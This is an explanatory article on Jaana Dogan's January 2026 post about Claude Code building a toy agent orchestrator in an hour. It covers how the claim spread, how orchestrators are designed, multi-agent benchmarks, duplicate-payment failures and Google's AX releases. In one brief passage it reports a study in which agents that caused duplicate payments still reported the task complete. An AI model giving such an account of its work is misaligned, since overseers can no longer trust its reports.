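# Jaana Dogan's January 2026 post on Claude Code: a year of Google work and a one-hour prototype

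## What Dogan posted and how it spread

In early January 2026 Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, posted on X about testing Claude Code, a programming tool from Google's competitor Anthropic. She and her colleagues had been trying since the previous year to build a distributed agent orchestrator, a system that starts, coordinates and tracks many AI agents running on several machines. She gave Claude Code a description of the problem, and she wrote that in an hour it generated what they had built in 2025. The post drew millions of views within days. In replies over the following day or so, Dogan explained that she had made a toy version, her term for a working prototype that shows the design but isn't ready to serve real users or handle failures. She also said Google had built several versions of the system, none of which was clearly the best. News sites in several countries repeated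 the comparison between an hour and a year, and many of their headlines didn't mention that Dogan had made only a toy version.

### Dogan and the tool she tested

At the time, Dogan was a principal engineer working on the Gemini API, the interface through which outside developers send requests to Google's Gemini models. Principal engineer is a senior technical rank, but well below head of the product. Her background is in infrastructure for large systems. The programme of O'Reilly's *Build Systems that Drive Business* (2018), a conference in San Jose, lists her as a Google engineer working on observability, the practice of instrumenting software so that engineers can see what it is doing as it runs. In October 2020 she left Google Cloud for Amazon's cloud division, and Governor (2020) covered the move as news in *AWS levels up in open source observability*. According to the trade site PPC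 Land, she has worked at Google for more than twelve years over several stints, and also spent time at the code-hosting company GitHub.

She had also been thinking about AI infrastructure for some time. In March 2025 she complained publicly that no interface to a large model combined composable layers, two-way streaming of several media and state management (keeping track of where a job or conversation stands) (Dogan, 2025). Her firm views on how such systems should look made her a good judge of the test's result, but they also meant she already knew a good answer when she asked.

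A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text, including code, that produces text in reply to text. On its own, it can write a function but cannot open a file or check whether the function runs. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until a task is done. The harness is the software around the model that runs this loop and provides tools, context and permissions. Two agents with the same model can perform quite differently if their harnesses differ, which is why Dogan specifically mentioned the harness when she praised Anthropic.

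Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It runs mainly in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. In Every's interview *The Secrets of Claude Code From the Engineers Who Built It* (2025), two of its engineers attribute much of its success to running there, because it can access everything an engineer can at the terminal.

The agent repeats the same few steps many times during a task. First it gathers context by listing the folder, searching for relevant names and reading relevant files, and the harness adds the results to the model's input. Next the model chooses an action, such as creating a file, changing some lines or installing a library, and the harness carries it out. The agent then checks the work by compiling the code, running a test or starting the program, and reads the output. Any error message becomes context for the next round. This cycle of testing, reading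 the result and correcting the work is called a verification loop, and Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, puts it at the top of his advice to users. The agent stops when the model judges the task finished or the user steps in.

Dogan started from scratch, with no Google code for the agent to read. The agent had little context beyond her few paragraphs of description and anything it looked up, so nearly everything in the result must have come from that description, the model's training, or her corrections.

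In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani distinguishes two ways of working with agents. A conductor guides one agent in real time, as in an ordinary Claude Code session. An orchestrator hands work to several agents, each with its own context, and checks on them while they run. Dogan used Claude Code, a tool of the first kind, to write software for orchestrating several agents.

Claude Code had improved a great deal in the months before her test. On 27 December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison reproduced a post by Cherny on his blog (Willison, 2025). Cherny wrote that a year earlier Claude had struggled to write terminal commands without punctuation errors and worked for only seconds or minutes at a time. He reported that in the previous thirty days he had merged 259 sets of changes, adding about 40,000 lines and removing 38,000, and that Claude Code with Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 had written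 every line. Cherny had a product to promote, and line counts measure volume rather than quality, but many programmers were testing Claude Code for themselves that week. The Applied AI Observer's *Claude Code Goes Viral* (2026) traces a surge of interest to the end of December, when Anthropic doubled its usage limits as a holiday gift and developers with time off began posting what they had made. Dogan ran her test during the same holiday lull.

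### The posts of 3 and 4 January

Outlets disagree on the date of the first post because it went up close to midnight in Europe. The post's X identifier encodes a time of 23:57 UTC on 2 January, which was Friday afternoon in California and 00:57 on Saturday in Central Europe. The times below are in Central European Time, which PPC Land's times also match.

Dogan opened her post with "I'm not joking and this isn't funny". She wrote that people at Google had been trying to build distributed agent orchestrators since the previous year, that there were various options, and that "not everyone is aligned". In the sentence that spread widely, she said she had given Claude Code a description of the problem and "it generated what we built last year in an hour".

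Dogan immediately began to qualify this in a follow-up, which Willison (2026) reproduces with the first post. She wrote that the result was not perfect and that she was still iterating on it, so the hour covers only the first generation of the system, not the time she spent on it afterwards. She also told people who doubted coding agents to try one in a domain where they were already expert, and to build something complex from scratch "where you can be the judge of the artifacts".

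Just after three in the morning, two hours after the first post, she explained why she had praised a competitor. She wrote that the industry had never been a zero-sum game, so it was easy to give credit, and that Claude Code was impressive work that made her more motivated. According to The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026), she told one user that Google allowed Claude Code only for open-source projects, and when another asked when Gemini would reach this level, she replied that people were working hard on "the models and the harness". In another reply, quoted by PPC Land, she said the goal was to beat Anthropic.

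When someone asked about the prompt, Dogan replied on 3 January that it was three paragraphs long and contained no real details, because she could not share anything proprietary. She said that she was testing Claude Code by making "a toy version" based on ideas that already existed. She called it a toy version on the first day, although much of the coverage treats this as something she conceded later, under pressure.

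She also compared the result with her own past forecasts. By her account, AI tools could complete a single line of code in 2022 and handle whole sections in 2023. By 2024 they could work across several files and build simple apps, and in 2025 they could create and restructure entire codebases. In 2022 she had not believed that the 2024 abilities could ever work at the scale of a global product for developers. In 2023 she thought the present level was five years away, and it arrived in about two. These are her own recollections, and she offered no written forecasts from the time. They do explain the tone of the first post, which she wrote after twice underestimating progress in a field where she builds products for a living.

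Dogan posted the long clarification at 4:49 on the morning of 4 January, about 28 hours after the first post, to "cut through the noise". She wrote that Google had built several versions of the system during the previous year, each with tradeoffs, and that "there hasn't been a clear winner". A coding agent prompted with the best surviving ideas could produce a decent toy version in an hour or so. She said it took years to learn such ideas, ground them in products and arrive at lasting patterns, but building was no longer hard for someone with that knowledge, and starting from scratch kept the result free of old baggage. She acknowledged that organisational inertia could be real, but said that infrastructure serving many uses in a large company was also difficult in itself. She described her weekend prototype as a useful starting point but not production-grade, meaning able to serve real users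 reliably, securely and at scale, and to be maintained over time.

Dogan's clarification said that she had prompted agents with the surviving ideas, but also that the quality had surprised her because she had not prompted in depth about design choices. In a reply the same day, which PPC Land quotes, she wrote that the past twelve months had been about validating different options. She had finished the year sure of the best architecture, and Claude Code arrived at the same one "without instructions". These statements could all be true if her three-paragraph prompt conveyed the general ideas and left the architecture open, but only the prompt itself could confirm that.

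### What one expert's test can establish

Willison, The Decoder and PPC Land quote Dogan more fully than other outlets, but none of them gives the prompt, the code, test results, the name of the model or the number of engineers behind the earlier versions. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage mirrors, one user asked why anybody would withhold a three-paragraph prompt and called the story empty without it. The complaint has some force, because the prompt would seem safe to publish. Dogan had kept proprietary details out of it so that she could use it with an outside tool. Google's rules for its staff may have prevented her from sharing it, but she didn't say so in the posts that these outlets quote.

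Without the code, outsiders can't check how complete the agent's orchestrator is or what happens when one of its machines fails. Without test results, they have only Dogan's opinion of its quality. The model was probably Opus 4.5, which Cherny was using as his default at the time, but that is a guess from context. Without the size of the team, nobody can work out how much labour the year involved, since it could have been two engineers working part-time or twenty working full-time. It is also unclear whether the hour was the agent's running time or Dogan's own working time, and whether she had made earlier attempts that failed.

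Even so, the report is useful evidence, because one success is enough to show that something is possible if the witness is competent and honest. Dogan was competent by any ordinary standard, and she was praising a rival of her own product, as Hacker News users pointed out in her defence. One of them wondered, though, whether Google still held its stake in Anthropic, in which case the company would gain either way. Her account makes it reasonable to believe that in January 2026 a coding agent could, at least once, turn a short description into a prototype whose design an expert recognised as right.

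People tend to post striking results and not dull ones, so a feed full of successes reveals little about how often Claude Code fails. laserlight, a Hacker News user, had the opposite experience with a much simpler job, converting an Excel file to a structured format. Claude Code took four hours and many prompts, and by the end it was breaking earlier fixes to add new features. The same user then wrote a version with the autocomplete in Cursor, a code editor, also in four hours, and got a clean structure that was easy to extend. Neither this trial nor Dogan's was repeated, so together they give some idea of how widely results varied but don't show the average.

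An evaluator's background also affects their judgement. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu admits to this kind of bias, having spent the first decade of a career at a company whose testing methods happen to suit coding agents. Luu had recommended fuzzing, or feeding a program masses of random or malformed input to see where it breaks. A sceptical reader tried it with Claude and found several classes of bugs.

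That reader was doing roughly what Dogan had asked of sceptics. Her advice makes sense because a demonstration can run perfectly and still rest on a bad design, which only someone who knows the field will notice. A contributor to *Claude Code – how much hype, how much true wizardry?*, a thread on the Python language's discussion forum, similarly said that users have to check Claude's work, and that those who can't will end up with code full of problems, which may be acceptable in a toy prototype. The drawback is that an expert also writes the prompt, which can hint at the answer, and Dogan's advice doesn't address that. On Hacker News, one user asked whether she could have written her problem statement a year earlier. Another recalled the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really picking up cues from its questioner.

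### From post to headline

PPC Land reported that the post received 5.4 million views "within hours". The article also quotes posts made 28 hours after the first, so the count may have been taken a day or more after the original post. Telecomlive's *From coding to Vibe Coding* (2026) reported that the figure had passed seven million by 9 January.

Readers tended to interpret the post according to their existing views. howielab, writing in the Chinese-language newsletter *從 X 上的熱推*, sorted them into those who saw proof that Google was slow, those who saw a triumph for Claude Code and those who feared for their jobs, and blamed X's short format for stripping out the context. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, was in the first group and replied with a comment about bureaucracy.

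Hacker News commenters were mostly sceptical. The best argument came from a user who guessed that Claude Code could write one to three thousand lines of sound code in an hour. A Google team that took a year to write the same amount would have averaged about ten lines a day. The user found that absurd and concluded that the team had spent the year learning, discarding versions and waiting for other teams. The line count is a guess, but the conclusion agrees with Dogan's own account of a year spent validating options. Another user mocked the doubters with a parody of a programmer who insists that the meetings and the quarrels over naming are the real work.

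The claim changed as people and the press repeated it. Rohan Paul, an AI engineer with a following on X, posted an early paraphrase on 3 January, writing that Claude Code had "matched 1 year of team output in 1 hour". Dogan had written "we" and compared the result with something built last year, whereas Paul compared it with everything a team produced in twelve months. SlashGear's *Google Programmer Claims AI Solved A Problem That Took Human Coders* then reversed the order of the posts, presenting Dogan's original as a comment beneath Paul's, where she revealed that she was his source.

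Some reports also overstated how long the work took. Dogan's "since last year", posted in the first days of January, could mean anything from a few weeks to a year. Her later mention of the last twelve months supports "a year" as the calendar period, but not as a year spent writing code. It does not support "over a year", which appears in Telecomlive's notice and in Rahul M's *'This Isn't Funny'* (2026). PPC Land and Storyboard18's *One year of Google's work done in an hour by Claude Code* (2026) both mistakenly place the work "throughout 2024". For someone writing in January 2026, last year is 2025, and the twelve months she mentioned go back only to January 2025.

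Some outlets altered her words inside quotation marks. ARY News' *Gemini tech chief reveals Claude Code solved year-long problem in one hour* (2026) overstated her position in its headline and reworded the first post but presented it as a quotation. It also reported that her colleagues had spent nearly a year "planning", although she had said that they built several versions. An article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, *Mühendislerin 1 yılda yaptığını yapay zeka 1 saatte bitirdi* ("AI finished in 1 hour what engineers did in 1 year"), quoted her as saying that the AI presented her in sixty minutes with the structure they had been arguing about for a year. The first post contains no such sentence. LatestLY's profile *Who Is Janna Dogan* misspelt her first name in its title.

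Articles varied in how prominently they reported Dogan's clarification that Claude Code had built a toy version. The Decoder put the clarification at the top of its article on 4 January and kept its headline. Rahul M reported that the output was not production-ready, but below an opening that called it a complex distributed system. Storyboard18 mentioned the "toy version" in the text and a year of Google's work in the title. Anyone who read these articles to the end would have learned roughly what Dogan had built. The shorter claim, that Claude Code built in an hour what took a Google team a year, lasted longer. It appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup *Claude Codes*, and PPC Land's *Why developers are obsessed with Claude Code* repeats the comparison with a year of building.

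## What an agent orchestrator does, and what a toy version leaves out

Dogan compared what Claude Code built in an hour with about a year of her team's work. Both systems remain private, but outsiders can work out roughly what the hour might have produced and what it probably left out. Engineers broadly agree on what an orchestrator has to do, and in May 2026 Google released an open-source system of the same kind, Agent Executor (AX), in an announcement Dogan co-wrote.

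### From a request to a result

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the analysis of a company merger to show what an orchestrator can add. A single agent searched the news and then companies' filings with the US securities regulator, following one lead after another, but its search was too narrow. An orchestrator assigned news and regulation to one agent, the filings to another and the effect on operations to a third, then combined their findings.

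When the orchestrator accepts the request, it gives the job an identifier and saves the request under it, so the user can close their laptop and ask about the job the next day. A planner, usually a language model, splits the request into smaller tasks and notes which have to wait for others. In the merger example, the three investigations can run at the same time, but the final summary has to wait for all three.

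The orchestrator then assigns an agent to each task, so it needs a list of the available agents and their abilities. The README for the first version of Google's *Agent Executor (AX)* (2026) shows such a list, called a registry, in which each entry has a name, a one-line description and a network address. The orchestrator also has to find a machine with spare capacity, start the agent there and give it the tools and permissions for its task.

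Agents on different machines don't share memory, so the orchestrator sends them instructions and collects their results. A network can deliver a message late, twice or not at all, and the software needs a rule for each case. The orchestrator also keeps a shared record of which tasks are complete, what the agents found and which files they changed. If two agents update the same entry at once, one update can overwrite the other.

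Last, the orchestrator collects the results. It has to decide how long to wait for a slow agent, whether to retry a failed task and what to do when two agents contradict each other.

Most of this is easy on one laptop. *Session-Tenant Compute & Sandbox Density with AX & Substrate* (2026), the abstract of a QCon AI talk that the Google engineer Shruti Nair will give on 16 December, notes that a harness such as Claude Code runs there as a single local process, so its user never notices scheduling or saved state. It gets harder with many machines and many users. Given three paragraphs about a distributed orchestrator, a coding agent could write code for every step above and show it working on one machine, but the demonstration would look much the same whether or not the code could handle a lost message.

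### Where reasonable designs differ

Teams disagree about whether a central controller should direct the agents. It can assign all the work and check the results, which keeps the job consistent but makes everything wait for one component. Agents can instead coordinate as peers, which removes the bottleneck but requires many agents to agree on how to divide the work.

Cursor, the company behind the code editor, tried two ways of coordinating agents. According to a summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, its engineers began with agents coordinating as equals. The agents held each other up by locking shared files or records, and they avoided risky work. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes the final design, in which planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete.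 With this design, Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project and produced more than a million lines of code. This is one company's experience without a controlled comparison, but Cursor found the weakness of its first design only by building it and running it at scale.

Another choice is between a fixed workflow and a plan that a model directs. In a fixed workflow, engineers write the order of the steps into the code. This makes it predictable and easy to test, which suits a job like processing invoices, but it can't handle a case nobody foresaw. A model can choose each step based on the last result, which suits open-ended research, though it may take different routes on two runs of the same request. AX's first version let a Gemini model plan by default, and users could also start from an agent of their choice.

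Designs also differ in how they recover from a crash. One method is to rebuild the run's state by replaying an event log, an append-only record of every step. Logs are small, and people can read them to find out what an agent did. But coding agents also install packages, edit files and leave programs running, and Nair notes in the abstract that a log of the conversation isn't enough to reconstruct the results. The alternative is to restore a snapshot, a copy of the agent's memory and files at one moment. A snapshot restores everything directly, but it takes more storage, is hard for a person to read and contains nothing that happened after it was taken.

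These choices affect each other. Replaying a program from the start works only if it makes the same decisions every time, as a fixed workflow can. A language model may not, so a team that lets one plan the work has to record each of its answers or rely on snapshots. Two options on each of three questions give eight possible designs, before anyone picks a database or a message format. Dogan hasn't listed the versions Google built, but a team could plausibly build several sensible ones and find a different fault in each.

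### Whether one arrangement of agents wins

Kim and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, published the first version of their study in December 2025, a few weeks before Dogan's post. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents worked in parallel without communicating, and the software joined their outputs at the end.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator handed out the tasks and reviewed the results.
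- In a decentralised team, the agents debated as peers until they reached agreement.
- A hybrid team had an orchestrator, and its agents could also message each other.

The researchers ran these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the prompts, tools and total amount of reasoning the same, so that a team couldn't score higher just by reasoning more. The first version covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark across four benchmarks. A revised version in 2026 added two benchmarks closer to programming, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and brought the total to 260 combinations.

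The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark, then the highest and lowest changes that Kim and colleagues report for a team. The changes are relative, so +80.8% raises a success rate of 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Highest change with a team | Lowest change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
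| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
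| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%. In these figures, no arrangement, including the single agent, came first on more than two of the six benchmarks.

The records of individual runs help explain the spread. Financial analysis splits naturally into parts that agents can study at the same time. In PlanCraft, a single agent can make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into the grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting task was necessary, and the messages between agents used up part of the budget.

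The number of turns grows quickly with the size of the team. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns T to the number of agents n with the formula T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, which predicts about 24 turns for three agents and about 69 for six. They conclude that, under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four.

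They also propose that adding agents helps little or does harm once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They call this threshold their most robust finding, and it fits the results on SWE-bench Verified, but the evidence is weaker than that description suggests. On Workbench, a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and a decentralised team still did better. In the revised analysis, the regression term linking a strong single agent to smaller gains from a team was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for similarities among results from the same benchmark. They also ran only 20 tasks from each of the two newer benchmarks, so a difference of two or three per cent on SWE-bench Verified could easily be chance.

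Two other figures need careful reading. In the Google Research post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) wrote that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. According to the revised study, these factors estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. Kim and Liu also wrote that their model picked the best arrangement for 87% of unseen task configurations. In the revised study, those configurations come from the benchmarks the researchers used to fit the model, and the model predicts success rates much less accurately for a new kind of task.

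*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) later pointed out that Kim and colleagues matched reasoning budgets only on average and described no limit enforced during each run, so some teams may have used more than their share. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams under equal budgets on a different task, answering questions that require linking several facts. Single agents matched or beat the teams in three families of models. The paper attributes this to information lost each time one agent condenses its findings into a message for another.

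*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built applications, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) used per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that. Eight is well above the three or four that Kim and colleagues suggest, but the two studies measured different things, and low token use doesn't guarantee a working application.

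All this supports Dogan's statement that there was no clear winner, but only on how to arrange the agents. Kim and colleagues did not vary how a system stores its state or recovers from a crash. Their runs averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few thousand words, and jobs that last for hours or days raise problems that don't appear in such short runs.

### What production use adds

In *Introducing Agent Executor, Google's distributed Agent Runtime*, Dogan and Bao (2026) give those longer jobs as the reason for releasing AX. They write that agents can now work for hours or even days, but such runs are fragile and hard to manage. Their 20 May post lists five capabilities, each of which deals with something a toy version can ignore.

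The first is durable execution, which means saving a program's progress so that it can resume after a crash or a long wait. AX does this with an event log and snapshots. A toy version can hold everything in memory, because its author is watching and can restart it.

AX also has a single writer, a controller that receives updates from agents and tools and applies them to a session's state one at a time. Two agents that finish at the same instant therefore can't overwrite each other's updates. Someone might run a toy version without this safeguard dozens of times before two updates collided.

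Sandboxes are closed environments that protect the rest of the system from agents by limiting their access to it. Agents often run code that a model has just written and no person has read. On a developer's own machine, the worst result is usually some lost files, but on a shared service the same code might read another customer's data.

Client reconnection lets a user who loses the connection to the server resume a session where it left off. AX numbers the events in each session. If the connection drops after event 12, the user's program reconnects and sends the number 12, and the server sends everything from event 13 onwards.

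The fifth capability, branching, lets a user copy a session at a checkpoint and continue it in another direction. A developer could use this to try two fixes from the same starting point.

According to Nair's abstract, an agent's session is idle for 50% to 95% of the time while it waits for a model's reply or a person's approval, so keeping a machine running for each session wastes most of that capacity. To avoid this, Agent Substrate, a companion project that Google announced with AX, takes a snapshot of the waiting agent in about 460 milliseconds, frees 92% of its memory and restores it in under 200 milliseconds when the reply arrives. This fits ten times as many agents on the same hardware, according to the abstract. These are Google's own figures. A toy version with one user gains almost nothing from this, but a service with millions of sessions may be unaffordable without it.

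A production orchestrator also needs monitoring, control over who may use which agent, and a way to install a new version without cutting off running sessions. Nair's abstract mentions that last problem among the things that broke inside Google.

Dogan hasn't said which of these features her toy version had. It may well have had an event log, since a basic one needs little code, and AX itself stores its log by default in SQLite, a small single-file database. It is much harder to make recovery work correctly no matter when a machine fails.

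### A crash after a payment

Suppose an agent has a twenty-step job, and step 12 is to pay a supplier $500. The agent sends the instruction and the bank makes the payment, but the agent's machine crashes before the bank's confirmation arrives.

A toy version that keeps its state in memory loses it when it restarts. It begins again at step 1, repeats eleven steps, and pays the supplier a second time at step 12.

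A system that logs each step handles most crashes better. If the machine fails during step 8, while the agent is summarising a document, the orchestrator reads the first seven results from the log and reruns only the summary. In the payment case, the log contains results for steps 1 to 11 but not step 12, because the confirmation never arrived. An orchestrator that follows the log runs step 12 again and pays the supplier a second time, for a total of $1,000.

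Changing the order of the entries doesn't solve this. If the orchestrator marks step 12 as complete before contacting the bank, a crash between the two leaves the supplier unpaid. If it records only that it is about to pay, an engineer reading the log after a crash can tell that a payment may have happened, but not whether to send the money again. The log and the bank's records are on different machines, and the orchestrator can't update both in one indivisible action.

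Checking with the bank before retrying can still lead to a duplicate payment if the original request is still on its way. The check finds no payment, the agent sends a second request, and then the first one arrives as well. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment, where requests failed in twelve different ways. Nine models worked through 25,930 runs in all, and a hidden ledger counted the actions that actually took place. Leading models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when it had gone through and only the reply was lost, but in 56% of runs when the original request was still on its way.

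Li proves that no amount of checking can rule this out. The proof compares a payment request that has vanished with one that is delayed and will take effect after a time δ. Until then, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that is sure to finish the job when the request has vanished must send it again within some time T, so it will do the same when the request is only delayed. If a payment takes a time λ to appear in the bank's list, the supplier gets two payments whenever δ is longer than T + λ. Waiting helps only if the bank guarantees a maximum delay, and few services publish one.

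The reliable solution is an idempotency key, a unique reference that the sender attaches to a request and the receiving service stores. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result without repeating the action. When Li let every action in the simulation accept a key, agents attached one 98% of the time and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying.

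In the example, the orchestrator should create the key before step 12 and write it to the log with the amount and the recipient. It sends the payment only after writing this entry. After the crash, it finds the payment instruction in the log with no result and sends the identical request with the same key. The bank's system finds the key in its records, makes no second payment and returns the original confirmation. The orchestrator logs the confirmation and goes on to step 13.

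The orchestrator has to send the saved request rather than ask the agent to write a new one. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that agents restored from a checkpoint wrote a new payment reference, so the bank paid again. None of the twelve agent frameworks they surveyed guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time window in which it happens. A quick retry then produces the same key, but a job that resumes days later would fall into a different window, and slightly reworded content would also change the key. Saving the key in the log is therefore safer for long jobs. If the bank accepts no keys at all, the paper proposes checking instead and acknowledges that duplicates remain possible.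 For large payments, it is sensible to stop and ask a person.

An expert trying out a prototype could easily miss all of this, because if nothing crashes, the toy version and the careful system complete the same twenty steps and produce the same output. The agent's own report may not reveal a failure either. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. AX's first README promised automatic recovery but did not mention idempotency keys, and it warned that the rules for resuming a run would change substantially.

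### How AX changed after its release

AX is the public system most similar to the one Dogan's team had been building, but neither its announcement nor its documentation identifies it as that system or traces it to her toy version.

The documentation does give AX a history that resembles Dogan's account. According to the README for version 0.2.1 of Google's *Agent Executor (AX)* (2026), teams across Google had built and run several distributed execution engines "over the years". Some patterns lasted, and the teams decided to build a common layer after realising that they kept solving the same problems. This fits her clarification that Google had built several versions, but it covers a longer period than 2025, and the README doesn't name the engines. According to the README, AX's developers also work on Google's internal runtime, which operates at a different layer, so the two are separate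 software but probably share ideas.

Version 0.1.0 came out on 20 May, the day of the announcement. A user typed a request, and a central controller with a built-in planner chose the agents and tools and logged every event. Users branched with the command "ax fork". According to the README, the developers were already in the middle of a major restructuring of the code.

By version 0.2.1, on 22 July, Google had removed the built-in planner. AX now ran complete harnesses, starting with Google's own coding agent Antigravity, in environments that it could suspend and resume. Forking, previously a working command, was now listed as a planned feature. Google described a significant architectural redesign and was not accepting code from outside contributors. In version 0.2.3, published on 13 August, the list of plans no longer included forking. The README no longer documented the option for requesting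 missed events after a lost connection, although its diagram still showed resumable connections. Within three months, two of the five capabilities in the May announcement had disappeared from the instructions. The abstract for the December talk mentions both, so Google seems to have reworked rather than abandoned them.

The September version looks different again. InfoQ's *Google Open-Sources AX a Kubernetes Style Orchestrator for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares it to Kubernetes, the standard open-source system for running software across many machines. In both, the user describes the desired setup in a file, and the software creates it. Google's *AX*, the project's website, lists four building blocks. A Task is an isolated run with limits on computing power and memory. A Workspace contains the code and tools the agent needs, a Gateway sets which network addresses the agent may reach,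 and a Model holds the model's settings and secret keys. In the site's demonstration, a user creates a file inside a running task, suspends the task, resumes it and finds the file still there. The site also advertises billions of tasks per cluster but gives no measurements, and the file format is labeled "v1alpha1", which by convention marks an early version that may change.

The infrastructure beneath orchestrators has settled sooner. In *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*, Bradstock (2026) announced on 5 November that Agent Substrate had reached version 1.0 and was generally available on Google's Kubernetes service. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes, had accepted the project into its Sandbox programme for young projects.

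In about four months, AX went from coordinating agents through a planner to hosting whole harnesses, and then to running tasks that users describe in files. The developers changed the basic design twice even though they could draw on Google's experience with several earlier engines. They said in May that they were building in public to test every design decision before a stable release. A coding agent can help them write each redesign faster, but they still need users to try it to learn whether it is an improvement.

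### Brooks's ninefold estimate

Software engineers have known for decades that a working program takes much less work to build than a product. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, quantified the difference in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He cited newspaper stories about two programmers in a garage who outdo a large team, and asked why companies hadn't replaced all their teams with such pairs. He answered that the pair and the team produce different things.

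The pair in the garage writes what Brooks called a program, which its author can run on the machine where it was developed. Brooks estimated that turning it into a product that anyone can run, repair and extend at least triples the cost, because this requires more general code, thorough testing and documentation. Making the program part of a larger system also at least triples the cost, because the program must then follow agreed interfaces, stay within limits on memory and other resources, and work with the other parts. Doing both produces a programming systems product, which costs about nine times as much as the original program.

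Dogan's toy version is close to what Brooks calls a program, and a production-grade orchestrator is what he calls a programming systems product. His factor of nine between the two explains only a small part of the gap between an hour and a year. If one engineer's year of about 2,000 hours produced a single production-grade orchestrator, a plain program with the same functions should have taken about 220 hours, or between five and six weeks, but Claude Code took one hour.

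Google built several versions, which narrows the gap further. If there were four, all production-grade and requiring equal work, a plain program for each would have taken about 55 hours, or seven working days. This is only an illustration, since Dogan gave no such numbers. With five engineers, the figure would be five times as large. Even with one engineer, a factor of about 55 remains to be explained by the time spent choosing a design, delays inside the company and the speed at which Claude Code writes code.

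Brooks's multipliers are also rules of thumb from his own experience. He gave them as minimums for software that customers ran themselves, so the factor may be higher for a service that has to run continuously. It may be lower if coding agents can also write the tests and documentation with little effort. The largest uncertainty is how complete Google's own versions were. Dogan wrote that her prototype wasn't production-grade, but she didn't say that the earlier versions were. If they were prototypes too, Brooks's distinction explains none of the difference.

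## Where the design knowledge came from

The time Google's engineers spent choosing a design may explain much of the remaining gap between Claude Code's hour and Google's year. On this argument, the engineers used 2025 to learn which designs work, and Claude Code's prototype drew on what they had learned. The hour would then cover only writing the code, and anyone starting without that knowledge would still have needed about a year.

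Dogan made much the same point in her clarification, calling it "totally trivial today" to take your knowledge and build a system again. In a reply quoted by PPC Land, Gene Sobolev described reproducing a system in about two hours, and credited three years of earlier work on it. Sobolev also said that a new idea had taken a few months to understand. The example doesn't show that the three years were necessary, since Sobolev doesn't mention anyone trying to build the same system without them.

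The argument holds only if Google's engineers learned something in 2025 that they couldn't have looked up, and if the prototype relied on it.

### Brooks on the hard part of software

Fred Brooks, who made the ninefold estimate, gave a general reason to expect that most of the year went into design. He thought that working out what a program should do was harder than expressing it in code. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulty of software into essence and accident. The essential work is designing, specifying and testing a set of interlocking concepts, such as what data a system keeps and how its parts interact. The accidental work is expressing those concepts in a programming language and making them run on a particular machine.

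Brooks used this to set a limit on how much a tool can speed up the work. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of the total effort, a tool that removes all of it multiplies speed by 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental work makes up at least nine-tenths of the effort, and he doubted that it did.

In Dogan's comparison, one engineer's year divided by Brooks's factor of nine is still about 220 hours of work. Under this formula, removing accidental work alone could cut that to one hour only if accidental work made up more than 99.5% of the total. Designing the distributed system would then have taken an hour at most, which is hard to believe of something Google built several times. Either people had done the design work before the hour began, or Claude Code did some of it.

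Brooks largely ruled out the second possibility, and this is the weakest point of his argument today. He considered programs that generate other programs from a statement of the problem, and thought that in most cases a person would also have to specify how to solve it. He allowed exceptions, such as generators for sorting programs, where a few parameters described the problem, engineers already knew many methods of solving it, and analysis had produced explicit rules for choosing among them. He found it hard to imagine how this could extend to ordinary software.

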